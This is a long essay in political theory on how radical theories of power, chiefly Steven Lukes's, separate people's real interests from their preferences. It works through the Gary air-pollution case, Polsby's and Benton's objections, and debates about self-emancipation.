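# Real Interests in Radical Theories of Power

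## Why a theory of power needs an account of interests

In political theory, a radical theory of power holds that people can be dominated through their own wants. Most accounts of power deal with cases in which someone stronger makes a person settle for something other than what they want. Radical theorists add that the strong can sometimes bring others to want what suits the strong. Those people then accept, without being forced, arrangements that harm them.

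The word "harm" is difficult to apply to someone who gets what they want and does not complain, because that person appears to be doing fine. An observer who says the person has been harmed must be judging the outcome by something other than what the person wants. Theorists call this standard the person's *real interests*, meaning what is in a person's interest even if they do not now want it. A *preference* is what a person actually wants, whether they say it, show it in their choices or keep it to themselves. A radical theory works only if a person's real interests can differ from their preferences.

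Much of the modern debate goes back to *Power: A Radical View*, a very short book that the political and social theorist Steven Lukes published in 1974. In 2005 he reprinted the text almost unaltered and added two long chapters in which he defended his view and offered second thoughts. A third edition appeared in 2021.

### Three views of power

The 1974 book came late in an argument about American democracy. In the 1950s the sociologists C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter had described a small group at the top making all the important decisions, Mills in the country as a whole and Hunter in a single city of half a million people. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, replied that neither had examined a range of actual decisions to see who got their way.

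For Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do, where A and B may be people, groups or institutions. To measure this in New Haven, Connecticut, he examined individual decisions in three areas of policy (urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations). For each one, he recorded who had proposed the option that won, who had vetoed someone else's proposal and who had lost, and then he totalled the results. Different people won in different areas, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. He and his allies became known as pluralists. Lukes calls their approach the one-dimensional view. On this view, power is visible when preferences openly clash over a decision and one side gets its way.

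Two other political scientists, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, pointed out in 1962 that A can also win by preventing the argument from starting. If A can confine public debate to questions that are harmless to A, a tally of decisions will show only a lively contest over those questions. They used the term "nondecision" for the suppression of a challenge before it reaches the point of decision. In Baltimore, they traced how the mayor and business leaders used appointments and task forces to deflect the demands of Black residents before they became politically threatening. A researcher who adopts this two-dimensional view looks beyond formal decisions for grievances that people hold but cannot get onto the agenda.

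Bachrach and Baratz went no further than grievances, though. They thought a researcher who can find no conflict, open or hidden, must presume that people agree with the way things are. They conceded that such agreement might not be genuine, and suggested that this was perhaps a problem for a philosopher.

Lukes argued that A exercises power over B by making B do what B does not want to do, but also by "influencing, shaping or determining his very wants". This can happen in ordinary societies, through control of information, the mass media and upbringing. People may accept their place because they can imagine no alternative, see it as natural, or believe that God ordained it. This is the *third dimension of power*, which secures compliance by shaping beliefs and desires so that no grievance arises. Lukes also dropped the assumption that power must be deliberate or always belong to identifiable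 individuals, so on his account an institution can exercise power by doing nothing.

Some of the best evidence for the third dimension of power comes from Dahl. As Lukes notes, Dahl wrote that leaders shape preferences as well as respond to them, and that the populace of early nineteenth-century New Haven shared its patricians' belief in their right to govern. But Dahl's method could identify power only where preferences visibly clashed, so he had no way to count this shaping of preferences as power.

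Lukes illustrates the differences with a case from the political scientist Matthew Crenson. Gary and East Chicago are neighbouring cities in Indiana that had equally dirty air and similar populations in the middle of the twentieth century. East Chicago, home to several steel companies, took action to clean its air in 1949. Gary, which was built by US Steel and depended on it for its prosperity, waited until 1962. A count of decisions in Gary for most of those years would show no victories for the company, because the issue was hardly contested. One campaigner recalled that the company's executives would nod sympathetically, agree that pollution was terrible and do nothing one way or the other. Crenson argued that US Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue from emerging. Lukes places the study on the border between the second view and the third, because Crenson also argued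 that local institutions can influence what people choose to care about.

Crenson could describe US Steel's silence as an exercise of power only by assuming that the people of Gary had an interest in clean air, whether or not they asked for it. Few people would deny that the residents had an interest in not being poisoned, but this is still a claim about interests, and it can't be established from the record of who said what in Gary.

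### What each view assumes about interests

People constantly affect one another in ways that nobody would call power, so any definition of power has to pick out the effects that matter. In 1974, Lukes said that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a manner contrary to B's interests. He later judged this formula too narrow because it covers only domination, and A can also be powerful by advancing B's interests. Theorists can also define power without a theory of B's interests. The sociologist Talcott Parsons tied power to authoritative decisions in pursuit of collective goals, and the philosopher Hannah Arendt tied it to the human ability to act in concert.

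Parsons's definition of power excludes threats without legitimate backing, and Arendt's treats power and violence as opposites. Lukes objects that both definitions leave out what most students of power set out to explain, which is how some people get others to comply by overcoming or preventing their opposition. He does not call the definitions irrational, and they work well for studying cooperation. But anyone who wants to study power *over* people, and to say what is objectionable about it, has to say what the people subject to it stand to lose.

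Lukes argues that each of the three views of power already contains an account of interests. He calls these accounts liberal, reformist and radical, though he warns that the labels are extremely crude. The liberal takes people as they are and identifies their interests with the preferences they express through political participation, such as voting, lobbying or speaking at meetings. The reformist also goes by what people want, but thinks the political system gives some wants more weight than others, and so includes wants that people have concealed or stopped voicing. The radical thinks the wants themselves may be products of a system that works against the people who have them. In such cases, the radical identifies people's interests with what they would prefer if they were able to make the choice.

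Suppose three residents of Gary in 1955 have never complained in public about the smoke. The first has weighed it up and would rather the town left the steelworks alone. The second curses the company at home but sees no point in complaining to anyone else. The third has grown up thinking that air is always like this and does not mind it. A liberal, who judges interests by political participation, finds no sign that clean air is in the interests of any of them. A reformist finds such a sign in the second resident's private complaints. Only a radical has grounds to ask whether clean air is in the third resident's interests, and the radical must then explain why the third resident's contentment deserves less credit than the first's.

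The step from reformist to radical is much bigger than the step from liberal to reformist. Liberals and reformists disagree about where to look for preferences, but both are looking for existing preferences that a patient interviewer could find. The radical appeals to a preference that B *would* have under other circumstances, which may not be a preference anyone actually has. In 1974 Lukes said that B must be choosing under "relative autonomy", that is, independently of A's power.

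Lukes calls the notion of interests "irreducibly evaluative" because telling someone that a policy is in their interest gives them, other things being equal, a claim to it. He applies this to all sides, including pluralists who equate interests with expressed preferences. They too have made a moral and political choice, but it is easier to overlook because it never requires them to contradict anybody.

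### Polsby's objection

Nelson Polsby, a pluralist political scientist and an ally of Dahl, attacked the idea of "real" interests in 1963, eleven years before Lukes's book. He objected to the theory that social classes have opposed interests by virtue of their position. Suppose a researcher who holds that theory finds workers and owners in a town in agreement. Polsby thought the sensible conclusion was that their interests coincide on this question. The researcher can instead say that the workers are mistaken about their interests, but then nothing the workers do could count against the theory, since resistance would confirm it and agreement would be taken as a sign that they had been misled. In Polsby's words, which Lukes quotes, the analyst can charge "false class consciousness" whenever "the class in question disagrees with the analyst".

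*False consciousness* is the standard term for mistaken beliefs or wants that help keep the people who hold them subordinate. Polsby complains that analysts can easily accuse people of false consciousness, and that the accused have no way to reply.

His second argument was about things that do not happen. For every event in a town's politics, infinitely many alternatives never happened. A researcher might reasonably study the ones that a good number of residents wanted and failed to get. But if outsiders may choose the important non-events without considering what residents want, they will choose the ones their politics lead them to expect. Raymond Wolfinger, another pluralist, added that when people do not behave as a theory predicts they would if left to themselves, either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong. He saw no way to tell which.

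One of Lukes's replies is that the difficulty of showing that A has exercised power does not entitle anyone to conclude that A has not. That is true, but a critic can grant that A may have exercised power and still reject every particular accusation. A better reply is that pluralists who treat the absence of complaint as proof of agreement have ruled out manipulated consent "by definitional fiat", so they also protect their theory from one kind of evidence. This seems right, but Polsby could still answer that a rule with a known bias is better than no rule, at least when the alternative is to let professors tell workers what is good for them.

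The most important reply to Polsby is that claims about real interests can be tested. Lukes insists that they rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute, and that it is for B, never A, to identify B's interests. Unless he can show this, Polsby's objection that the analyst can overrule everyone more or less stands.

### A Marxist vocabulary without the class theory

Polsby was describing a real view. The Hungarian Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács defined class consciousness in a way that would alarm a pluralist. In *Class Consciousness*, Lukács (1920) says it consists of the "appropriate and rational reactions" that a theorist imputes to a typical position in the process of production, not the sum or average of what the members of the class think. The theorist infers what people would think and feel if they could grasp their situation, and the interests arising from it, in relation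 to society as a whole. The Italian communist leader Antonio Gramsci, writing in a Fascist prison between 1929 and 1935, stayed closer to what ordinary people actually think. He thought that modern ruling classes govern largely by consent, which he called hegemony, and that the consciousness of the people they govern is divided. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci* explains, people hold beliefs that their own conduct contradicts. In a passage that Lukes quotes, Gramsci says that a subordinate group borrows its conception of the world from another group and follows it in "normal times", while its own conception appears in action, only occasionally and in flashes. An observer can at least look for such actions as evidence, whereas Lukács's imputed consciousness does not depend on what a survey of opinion would find.

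Lukes took from this tradition the terms "real interests" and "false consciousness", and the idea that consent may itself be a product of power. He dropped the premise that a person's place in production determines their interests. He wrote in 2005 that people have many interests of different kinds, which often conflict, and that their identities do not reduce to class. Bradshaw, the first critic to publish on the book, accused him in 1976 of "employing a Marxian notion in a very non-Marxist way". The description is accurate, but it need not be a criticism, since many people who reject Marx's theory of class still suspect that the powerful can manufacture consent.

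But Lukács had relied on the class theory to work out what workers would want if they saw clearly, and so to tell when they were failing to see. Without it, we know only that the third resident of Gary does not mind the smoke and that a stranger thinks he should. Anyone who keeps the vocabulary without the theory needs another standard for saying that A has wronged B when B is content, a problem the pluralists never had to address.

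## How Lukes's 1974 test of real interests works

On Lukes's 1974 definition, A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. Anyone who claims that A exercised power over B therefore has to show both that A affected B and that the effect went against B's interests.

Showing that A made a difference requires a counterfactual, a claim about what B would have done if A had behaved otherwise. Lukes uses "do" broadly, to include thinking, wanting and feeling. If A and B are in open conflict, B has already supplied the counterfactual by saying what B would do if A stopped interfering. If B has no complaint, anyone who claims that A made a difference needs other grounds for saying that B would have wanted something else, and must also explain how A kept B from wanting it.

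Lukes says that such a case may contain a *latent conflict*, in which the interests of those who exercise power contradict the real interests of those they exclude, although nobody is arguing. He explains in a note that if the excluded became aware of their interests, their wants would clash with those of the powerful. Anyone who claims that there is a latent conflict is therefore predicting what people would want in other circumstances, and that prediction can be wrong. Lukes contrasts this with the view of the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf, who treated certain interests as built into social positions, whatever the people in those positions thought. Lukes thought a researcher had to find out what people's interests were.

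### B's choice and the conditions behind it

The test takes up only a couple of sentences in the book. Lukes asked whether A could exercise power over B in B's real interests, for instance by forcing on B something B would later be glad of. He was inclined to say yes, but only until B recognises the interest, at which point the power relation ends. He saw that this answer would appeal to a tyrant, so he gave A no say in what B's real interests are. B identifies them by choosing "under conditions of relative autonomy and, in particular, independently of A's power". His only example is democratic participation.

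We can write the test as a simple function. Let C stand for the test conditions, meaning the circumstances in which B's choice counts as revealing B's real interests. They include the options open to B, what B knows, and who has influence over B. Then:

*B's real interests = what B would choose under C*

B's preference is what the same person chooses under conditions as they actually are, which we can call C₀:

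*B's preference = what B chooses under C₀*

B's real interests differ from B's preferences only if B would choose differently under C than under C₀. Since B is the same person in both cases, any difference comes entirely from the conditions. Whoever specifies C therefore largely specifies B's real interests, even though B does the choosing.

The phrase "independently of A's power" can be read in several ways, and they do not give the same answer for the Gary resident who has grown up with the smoke and does not mind it. If US Steel announces that it will accept any smoke ordinance the town passes, he is free of the company's power in one obvious sense. He still does not mind the smoke, so by the test clean air is not among his real interests. If a doctor also tells him what the smoke is doing to his lungs, he may well ask for clean air. A third reading imagines the town without US Steel,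 but the company built Gary, so there would be no town and no resident to ask.

The phrase is also circular. The test requires removing A's power over B while leaving harmless influences in place, since a person whom nobody had ever influenced would have no opinions about steelworks. But in Lukes's 1974 scheme, influence counts as power only if there is a conflict of interests, so we would have to know B's interests before we could tell which influences to remove. Removing all of A's influence does not help either, because that would include influence few people would call domination. For example, a pupil who learned to love music from a teacher would choose differently without that teacher.

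One way out is to describe relative autonomy without mentioning A's power, for example as having certain information and a secure vote. Lukes did not do this in the book. He acknowledged in a note that his view required "a sustained discussion of the nature of, and conditions for, autonomy", and sent readers to his earlier work. In the same note he quoted the political theorist William Connolly, who held that one policy is more in someone's interest than another if they would choose its results after experiencing both. This condition differs from independence, since a steelworker who has lived in a clean town has the experience but may still fear the company. The theorist Ted Benton later asked who is entitled to choose between such conditions.

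Sometimes removing A would change nothing. Suppose that US Steel and the local party machine could each have kept smoke off the agenda alone. If we remove only the company, smoke stays off the agenda, and the company appears to have had no power. Lukes therefore removes A along with any other condition that would have been enough to produce the same result. This is sensible, but C may then have to differ from the actual world in many ways, and the more it differs, the harder it is to be confident about what B would choose there.

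### Why Gary is an easy case

Lukes thought that Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution met both demands by justifying the counterfactual and explaining how A prevented it from coming true. Crenson first showed that neither pollution levels nor the make-up of the population could fully explain why some American cities acted on dirty air before others. He then compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana, Gary and East Chicago. Gary was dominated by one company, US Steel, and had a strong party organisation, while East Chicago had no strong party organisation when it acted in 1949. The issue eventually emerged in Gary largely because the state or federal government was threatening to act. Even then, US Steel influenced the content of the city's 1962 ordinance without taking any action on it.

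Because any two cities differ in many ways, Crenson turned to interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and was less likely to become one where industry kept quiet about it. Strong parties also held the issue back, since clean air does not supply the specific favours that party machines trade in. But where industry had a great reputation for power, a strong party made the issue more likely to arise, which Crenson attributed to party leaders trying to gain industrial influence.

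Crenson's statistical evidence is weaker than his narrative. Lukes notes that the highest correlation is 0.61 and that most lie between 0.20 and 0.40. On the usual interpretation, a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation between cities. Lukes also cites a critic, Newton, who thought Crenson had neglected more impersonal explanations, for example that some forms of city government are badly suited to dealing with air pollution.

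Lukes gives three reasons why the counterfactual is nevertheless easy to defend in Gary. Hardly anyone disputes that it is bad for people to be poisoned. The residents would very plausibly choose clean air if they had the choice and fuller information. Crenson's comparisons also show that similar people did make that choice, or made it with less difficulty, where industry had less power to prevent it.

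Lukes's original test required relative autonomy and independence from A's power, but did not mention fuller information. Presumably he thought of information as part of autonomy. Information matters a great deal in the case of the resident who does not mind the smoke, because he changes his mind when he hears from the doctor, not when the company promises to stay out of the way.

The comparison with other cities is also limited, because Crenson recorded whether air pollution became a political issue, which depends on whether people speak up as well as on what they want. His results are consistent with Gary's residents objecting to the smoke in private but keeping quiet in public. In that case, they would already want what is in their interests, and finding that out would not require a special test. The evidence that anyone shaped what residents wanted is much weaker, and consists mainly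 of Crenson's argument that local institutions can limit what people choose to care about.

Lukes counts inaction as an exercise of power only if the agent could have acted differently and could have found out the consequences. So even if clean air was in the residents' interests, US Steel did not necessarily exercise power over them. A company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over the public even if its scientists do not know about the danger, because they could have found out. Cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anyone supposed that smoking might be harmful. An early smoker may therefore have had a real interest in giving up tobacco even though nobody was dominating him by selling it.

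### Clean air and jobs

Lukes twice makes the Gary case conditional on cleaner air not causing unemployment. A steelworker who knows all about the smoke and fears nobody may still choose dirty air if he has good reason to think that strict controls would close the mill. By the test as it stands, dirty air is then in his real interests, which is an odd result for a case that should have been easy.

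In 2005 Lukes took up an answer from the political scientist Keith Dowding, who had written in 1991 that situations that restrict people's options may work against their "wider interests". If the steelworker has to choose between his health and his wages, his real interest lies in not having to make that choice. That would require pollution controls across the United States, so that no town lost out by cleaning its air.

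This seems right up to a point. The steelworker's choice shows which of two bad options he thinks is less bad, and it would be wrong to treat it as an endorsement of smoke. But Dowding's answer changes the options, which are part of C, and almost everyone would choose differently if they had more options. The steelworker would presumably also like to double his wages and halve his hours, and if any imaginable option counts, every job is against the interests of the person who does it. The options need some limit, such as what a government could bring about. National pollution controls meet that test, since Congress legislated for them in 1970. They also shift some of the responsibility away from US Steel, because no single company could have introduced them.

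The people of Gary also did not all face the same choice. Hurley's *Environmental Inequalities* (1995), a history of pollution in the city from 1945 to 1980, has separate chapters on middle-class, working-class and African American environmentalism. The working-class chapter is titled "Tired of Working in Pollution and Having It Follow Us Home", which suggests that workers had not happily accepted smoke in return for wages.

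People who want clean air may still do nothing to get it. Everyone in town benefits from cleaner air whether or not they campaigned for it, so each resident has a reason to leave the campaigning to others. Social scientists call this a collective action problem. Dowding, Dunleavy and colleagues argue in *Rational choice and community power structures* that both pluralists and their radical critics have misinterpreted power by ignoring such problems. In Dowding's terms, US Steel may have been "systematically lucky", meaning that the way society is structured gave it what it wanted without it having to act. But Dowding (2006) accepts in *Three‐Dimensional Power* that people may acquiesce in their own domination, and that an observer can explain their behaviour in ways they would not recognise.

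In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) reply that powerful people often help to make collective action difficult. American employers, for instance, have great leeway to punish workers who try to form a union, and face only mild penalties when they break the law. Lukes and Haglund agree that a researcher has to show that power is present and cannot assume it, but they see no reason to stop the explanation at the characteristics of the powerless. That is fair, and it means the matter has to be settled case by case. Whoever is right about Gary, silence is a poor guide to what people want when there is a collective action problem, because neither those who want change nor those who don't will act.

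### What people do when control loosens

Outside Gary, the counterfactual is often much harder to defend. Lukes asks whether we can always assume that victims of inequality would strive for equality if nobody exercised power over them, and whether this assumption is a form of ethnocentrism. He thinks a researcher can still find indirect, though never conclusive, evidence that an apparent consensus is not genuine.

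Lukes suggests looking at "abnormal times", when the apparatus of power breaks down or loosens. Gramsci, who had used religion as an example, thought that a church keeps its followers by endlessly repeating its arguments, and that the Church in France suffered incalculable losses when the Revolution cut it off from its followers. This suggests that faith needs continual reinforcement. But the revolutionaries were also campaigning against the Church, so people who stopped attending Mass may have been responding to a new power as well as to the absence of the old one.

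Lukes devotes one sentence to his modern example, the reaction of Czechs in 1968. That spring, Czechoslovakia's Communist leaders relaxed censorship and political control, and people who had kept quiet for years began to criticise the system openly. Soviet-led troops invaded in August.

The episode is strong evidence that the earlier silence did not amount to agreement, but weaker evidence that the regime had shaped what people wanted. People who voice opinions within weeks of the censors' departure probably had those preferences already and were afraid to express them. Lukes and Haglund discuss such a character, a Czech greengrocer in Václav Havel's essay "The Power of the Powerless", who puts a sign reading "Workers of the World, Unite!" among the onions and carrots in his window. He displays it because everyone else does and because refusing would put his peace and security at risk, not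 because he hopes to persuade anyone. An observer who counted the signs in shop windows would mistake this compliance for enthusiasm for communism.

A slower change of opinion would be better evidence that the regime had shaped people's wants, but it would be harder to interpret. People who turn against a regime over several years also read new newspapers and hear new speakers in that time, and it is hard to tell whether these brought out a want they already had or created a new one.

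Lukes also looked for evidence in ordinary times, by asking what people do when they see a chance to leave a subordinate position. He chose the Indian caste system because people within it seem to genuinely agree on values that outsiders reject. The sociologist M. N. Srinivas found that a low caste could rise in a generation or two by giving up meat and alcohol and adopting the rites and beliefs of the Brahmins, the priestly caste at the top. He called this Sanskritization. It seems to have been common, although forbidden in theory, and usually happened after the caste had acquired some wealth.

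Sanskritization shows that many people did not want the place the caste system gave them. As Lukes acknowledges, it is less clear that they objected to the system, since a caste that climbs a hierarchy seems to accept hierarchy. He replies that climbing broke the system's rules, because caste was in theory hereditary and unchangeable. But people can break a rule about who belongs at the top and still want a hierarchy. The castes Srinivas described were choosing between a low position and a higher one. To learn whether they wanted a caste system at all, we would have to see what they chose when abolishing it was also an option.

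Lukes cites the effects of universal suffrage as less ambiguous evidence, and suffrage comes close to the democratic participation he had named in his test. The political scientist A. H. Somjee followed five successive council elections in one village and found that respect for age, the cohesion of castes and kin groups, and the importance of family status gradually declined. But Somjee's evidence comes from only one village, and elections also bring in candidates with their own reasons for weakening old loyalties.

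Lukes found the mass conversions of Untouchables even more telling. Untouchables were the people ranked lowest in the caste system, and many now call themselves Dalits. At various times they converted to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which proclaimed equality and offered some hope of escape. In 1956 B. R. Ambedkar led a mass conversion to Buddhism. Twenty years earlier he had said in a speech that his self-respect would not let him accept Hinduism, and that a faith which refused people water and kept them out of its temples did not deserve to be called a religion.

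Converts abandon the religion that justifies the hierarchy, so conversion is much better evidence than Sanskritization that people rejected caste itself. Some converts may have had other motives, though. The conversions to Islam that Lukes mentions followed the Muslim conquest of Indian cities in the eleventh and twelfth centuries, when sharing the rulers' religion probably had advantages. He also notes that caste lines survived among Indian Christians and Muslims.

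The evidence on voting and conversion does not seem to support Lukes's conclusion that "the internalization of subordinate status is a consequence of power". Ambedkar, at least, had not internalised his status in 1936, and a researcher could have found his grievance by listening to him. In his 2005 introduction, Lukes quotes a list by the sociologist Charles Tilly of possible reasons why subordinate people comply. They may be resisting covertly, getting enough in return, or pursuing something else they value, such as esteem. They may comply because of force or inertia, or because they lack the means to rebel. Or they may be unaware of their true interests, because someone has misled them or because they know of no other way of seeing things. Lukes agrees with Tilly that all of these play a part, but a researcher needs a standard that departs from people's preferences only when they are unaware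 of their interests. Many of the others would also take a chance to escape once it became easy enough. To show that people had once been content, and that power had made them so, Lukes would need evidence of what they wanted before they had that chance.

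## Benton's paradox of emancipation

In 1981 the social theorist Ted Benton criticised Lukes's test from the left in "Objective Interests and the Sociology of Power". Polsby had worried that professors would overrule contented workers, but Benton, a socialist, worried that a movement might overrule the people it hoped to free. Those people could then hardly be said to have freed themselves.

### The dilemma

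Marx thought that the working classes had to free themselves, and the rules he drafted in 1864 for the International Workingmen's Association began from that premise. The political theorist William Clare Roberts finds the same conviction in many other movements in his 2024 essay *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*. Black abolitionists such as Frederick Douglass took as a motto Byron's lines telling bondsmen that those who want to be free must strike the blow themselves. Steve Biko wrote in apartheid South Africa that black people needed no go-between in the struggle for their emancipation.

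As Roberts points out, this conviction creates a puzzle. If the oppressed are able to free themselves, somebody has to explain why they haven't, and it can begin to look as if they have chosen their condition. The abolitionist Henry Highland Garnet told slaves that it was sinful in the extreme to submit voluntarily. A radical theory of power has a kinder explanation, which is that the powerful have shaped what the oppressed want. But anyone who accepts both this explanation and Marx's rule runs into Benton's problem, which we can set out in four premises:

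1. The powerful dominate a group partly through its members' own wants, so that the members accept arrangements that harm them.
2. To end the domination, somebody has to act against arrangements that the members now accept.
3. Emancipation has to be self-emancipation, which the members bring about by acting on their own judgement.
4. The members' own judgement is whatever they now want.

Respecting the group's present wants therefore leaves it dominated, but overriding them denies its autonomy and does not produce self-emancipation. Benton called this the *paradox of emancipation*.

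The only way out of the paradox is to give up one of its premises. A pluralist would deny that the powerful have shaped anyone's wants, and a paternalist would deny that people have to free themselves. With his 1974 test, Lukes in effect denies the fourth premise. If the members' own judgement is what they would choose under relative autonomy, an observer who appeals to that choice is still deferring to them. Most of Benton's objections are reasons to think this deference is an illusion.

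### Benton's objections to the test

Benton had to deal with three versions of the test. In different places in the 1974 book, Lukes separates real interests from preferences (which he calls subjective interests) by asking what people would want if they could choose, if they were aware of their interests, or if they had relative autonomy. These conditions concern options, knowledge and influence respectively, and a person could easily meet one without the others. The awareness condition also does little to help identify someone's interests, since it assumes that there are already interests to become aware of.

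Whichever version we choose, the conditions do not hold now and perhaps never will. B can't tell us what B would choose under them, so an observer has to judge on B's behalf. Benton concluded, in a passage Lukes quotes, that this is "still other-ascription of interests, and not self-ascription", meaning that the observer assigns interests to B rather than B stating them.

This is true, but it matters more in some cases than in others. A woman who says that her brother would hate a certain restaurant isn't choosing for him, because he can go there and tell her she was wrong. If the conditions never arrive, B cannot correct the observer, whose guess permanently replaces B's choice. Benton's objection is therefore very strong against claims that only a transformed society could test, but fairly weak against those that a doctor's visit could test.

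Benton also asked how an observer could know when enough of A's power had been withdrawn. Suppose US Steel promises to stay neutral on smoke in Gary, then loses its influence over the local newspaper, then stops being the main employer. The residents might give a different answer at each stage, and an observer who already believes that they want clean air will be tempted to stop when they ask for it. But if their answers stop changing as the company's influence shrinks, it hardly matters where the observer stops. A researcher could look for this pattern by comparing towns that depend on a single company to different degrees.

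Even if A no longer has power over B, a third party, C, may be shaping what B wants. For example, the French revolutionaries who cut the Church off from its followers had a message of their own. Lukes's wording covers this in principle, because it requires relative autonomy as well as independence from A. But the observer then has to look for C, then D, and so on. Removing every influence leaves what Bradshaw called an "asocial arena".

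Even if an observer could specify relative autonomy exactly, Benton saw no reason to let it determine B's real interests. B might choose differently after prayer, a course in economics or ten years' experience of the alternative, so whoever picks the condition largely picks the answer. Lukes could answer that removing A's power is the right way to test whether A produced B's contentment, just as a doctor who suspects a drug takes the patient off it. That seems right, but the test shows only where the contentment came from. A man who starts smoking as soon as his strict father dies had presumably abstained under his father's influence, but it doesn't follow that smoking is in his real interests.

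Benton's last objection concerns wants that people have had since childhood. To find out what B would want without them, the observer may have to imagine B growing up under quite different institutions. Benton doubted that the person who grew up there would still be B, and if it isn't B, it is unclear why that person's preferences would be evidence of B's interests. This is a serious difficulty for radical theorists, who are especially interested in people whom power has influenced since birth. But people don't always need a different childhood to change their minds. Lukes cites John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1869 that women learned from their earliest years to think of submission as their ideal, and that more and more women were aware of this. Presumably, these women had become aware of it without becoming different people.

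### Power without interests

Benton proposed a definition of power that, unlike Lukes's of 1974, does not refer to interests. On this definition, A has power if A has the capabilities and resources to achieve A's objectives, whether or not this harms anyone. A researcher in Gary could ask what US Steel was trying to do, what means it had and whether anyone could have stopped it, without working out what a contented resident would want in other circumstances.

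Benton's definition makes power much easier to investigate, but it has drawbacks. It leaves out effects that nobody aims at, which Lukes wanted to include, and US Steel may never have aimed to make anyone indifferent to smoke. It also leaves open the question that radical theorists started with. We could say that the company got what it wanted while the residents kept quiet, but not whether the residents had anything to complain about. That would still require a claim about their interests. The advantage is that this claim would be argued separately from the definition of power, and the residents could join the argument.

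The political theorist David West, quoted on the blog Social Theory Applied, agreed with Benton that Lukes "does not escape the paradox of emancipation". West still linked power to interests, but on his definition A exercises power by intruding on the way B forms interests. An observer can then object to the intrusion and let B say what B's interests are, but must still distinguish intrusion from ordinary influence.

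### Lukes's reply

Lukes quoted Benton at length in 2005 but did not try to rebut his objections one by one. He began by defending the role of the observer. Lukes thought critics were right to complain about Marxists who cared only about class or were dogmatic about other people's interests. But he argued that anyone who says power has shaped a person's beliefs and desires must be making a judgement distinct from those beliefs and desires, so "the very idea of power's third dimension requires an external standpoint". This is surely correct, and it answers the complaint that an observer is involved at all. It does less to answer Benton, whose point was that Lukes had claimed to leave the identification of interests to B.

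Lukes addressed the question of why one set of conditions should count more than others. He replied that what counts as a real interest depends on what one is trying to explain, and that the framework one uses must also be justified. For example, someone explaining why workers compromise with employers may take real interests to be material interests, while someone studying the seclusion of women in northern India may ask which basic capabilities it denies them. He saw no reason to expect a single list of real interests to settle every case.

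This attitude is sensible for a researcher choosing how to explain something, but it is less useful to a political movement. If an organiser tells a secluded woman that others are dominating her, and she asks by what standard, "the one that best suits my explanation" is unlikely to satisfy her.

Lukes also offered an example in which the people concerned had given their own answer. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum had written about women's development groups in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose members quickly stopped approving of traditions of deference that had once seemed good to them. Lukes wrote that he might have cited such cases in support of his 1974 test. He also quoted Nussbaum's argument about a woman who has no property rights, formal education or legal right to divorce, and who will very likely be beaten if she looks for work outside the home. If this woman says she endorses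 traditions of modesty and self-abnegation, Nussbaum thinks it is not clear that we should treat her endorsement as final.

The example avoids several of Benton's objections. Nobody had to imagine the women growing up in another society, and an observer could ask them what they thought. But Lukes accepted that the evidence is compelling only if one can show convincingly that no "third source" put pressure on the members, which is the worry Benton raised about C.

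Taken literally, this proviso is almost impossible to meet, because members of a women's group influence one another, and changing one another's minds may be part of the reason for meeting. It would be fairer to require that members could disagree, stay away or return to the old customs without being punished by the group. It would also help to know who joined, since the women most attached to deference may have stayed at home. The women also changed quickly, so they may, like the Czechs in 1968, have had reservations all along and gained only the confidence to voice them. If so, their case would support the possibility of self-emancipation but would be weaker evidence that power had shaped their wants.

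### Leaving the verdict to the group

The Andhra Pradesh example suggests a way out of the dilemma: treat an observer's claim about a group's real interests as a hypothesis that the group may later confirm or reject. In the meantime, the observer can argue and provide information, but can't claim the group's authority for anything more (whether an observer may ever intervene is a question about paternalism). Persuasion is a third option besides the two in Benton's dilemma, which are to leave people's wants alone or to override them. For example, a man who persuades his neighbour to see a doctor changes the neighbour's wish to stay at home without overriding it.

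The paradox wrongly assumes that a group's judgement is only what its members want now. Their judgement also includes what they come to think after they hear more and talk it over. The paradox would remain if power had shaped people so thoroughly that no argument could change their minds, but Lukes denies that this happens outside fictional dystopias. He holds that the third dimension of power is always confined to particular areas of life and is at most partly effective.

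This is a genuine test only if the group can say no. An observer who responds to every refusal by saying that conditions were not yet right is open to Polsby's original objection. To avoid it, the observer must state beforehand what the conditions are and what answer would count against the claim. Organisers in Gary, for example, might have predicted that residents who had heard from doctors and could vote in secret would ask for smoke controls within two years. If the residents then voted to leave the mill alone, the organisers would have to admit that they had been wrong about something, rather than extend the deadline.

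A harder problem is that someone may influence the confirmation itself. Imagine a young man who joins a strict religious sect and says that he was blind before he found it. His parents hire someone to talk him out of it, and he then says that he was blind while he was in the sect. He is sincere both times. If we accept the second statement only because it came later, we would have to reject it if he rejoined the sect and changed his mind again. On Lukes's 1974 account, a power relation ends once B recognises the interest that A was serving, so a government could apparently end its domination of dissidents by indoctrinating them until they were grateful.

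A later endorsement therefore matters only if the process that led to it was acceptable. We can ask whether the people concerned heard from anyone who disagreed, and whether they could have refused without serious consequences. We can also ask whether they still hold their new opinion after the organisers have left, and after learning exactly how the organisers persuaded them. Someone who finds out that the photographs that changed his mind were fakes will probably reconsider.

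Part of Benton's objection still applies, because somebody has to choose these standards too, and that choice will matter more if AI systems can produce agreement on demand. But it is easier for an observer to find out whether anyone deceived or threatened the women of Andhra Pradesh than to decide what is good for them, and the women can help to find that out themselves.

### Roberts and Suther on self-emancipation

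Roberts questions the premise that oppressed people stay oppressed because of what they want. He argues that Marx and Engels never held this view, and that they mocked other German philosophers for believing that people could free themselves by correcting their ideas. Marx and Engels attributed servitude to the way a society organises production. Roberts traces the theory of false consciousness to the practical problems Lenin faced as an organiser.

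Lenin's view of how workers become socialists seems to conflict with self-emancipation. Quoting the German socialist Karl Kautsky, he wrote that socialist awareness comes to the workers' struggle "from without", from educated members of the middle class, which seems to admit that somebody else would free the workers. On Roberts's more charitable reading, people who work fifty or sixty hours a week for starvation wages have many grievances but little time to work out how society might be organised differently. Lenin added in a footnote that workers do take part in developing socialist theory, and that they should study what intellectuals read instead of simplified "writing for workers".

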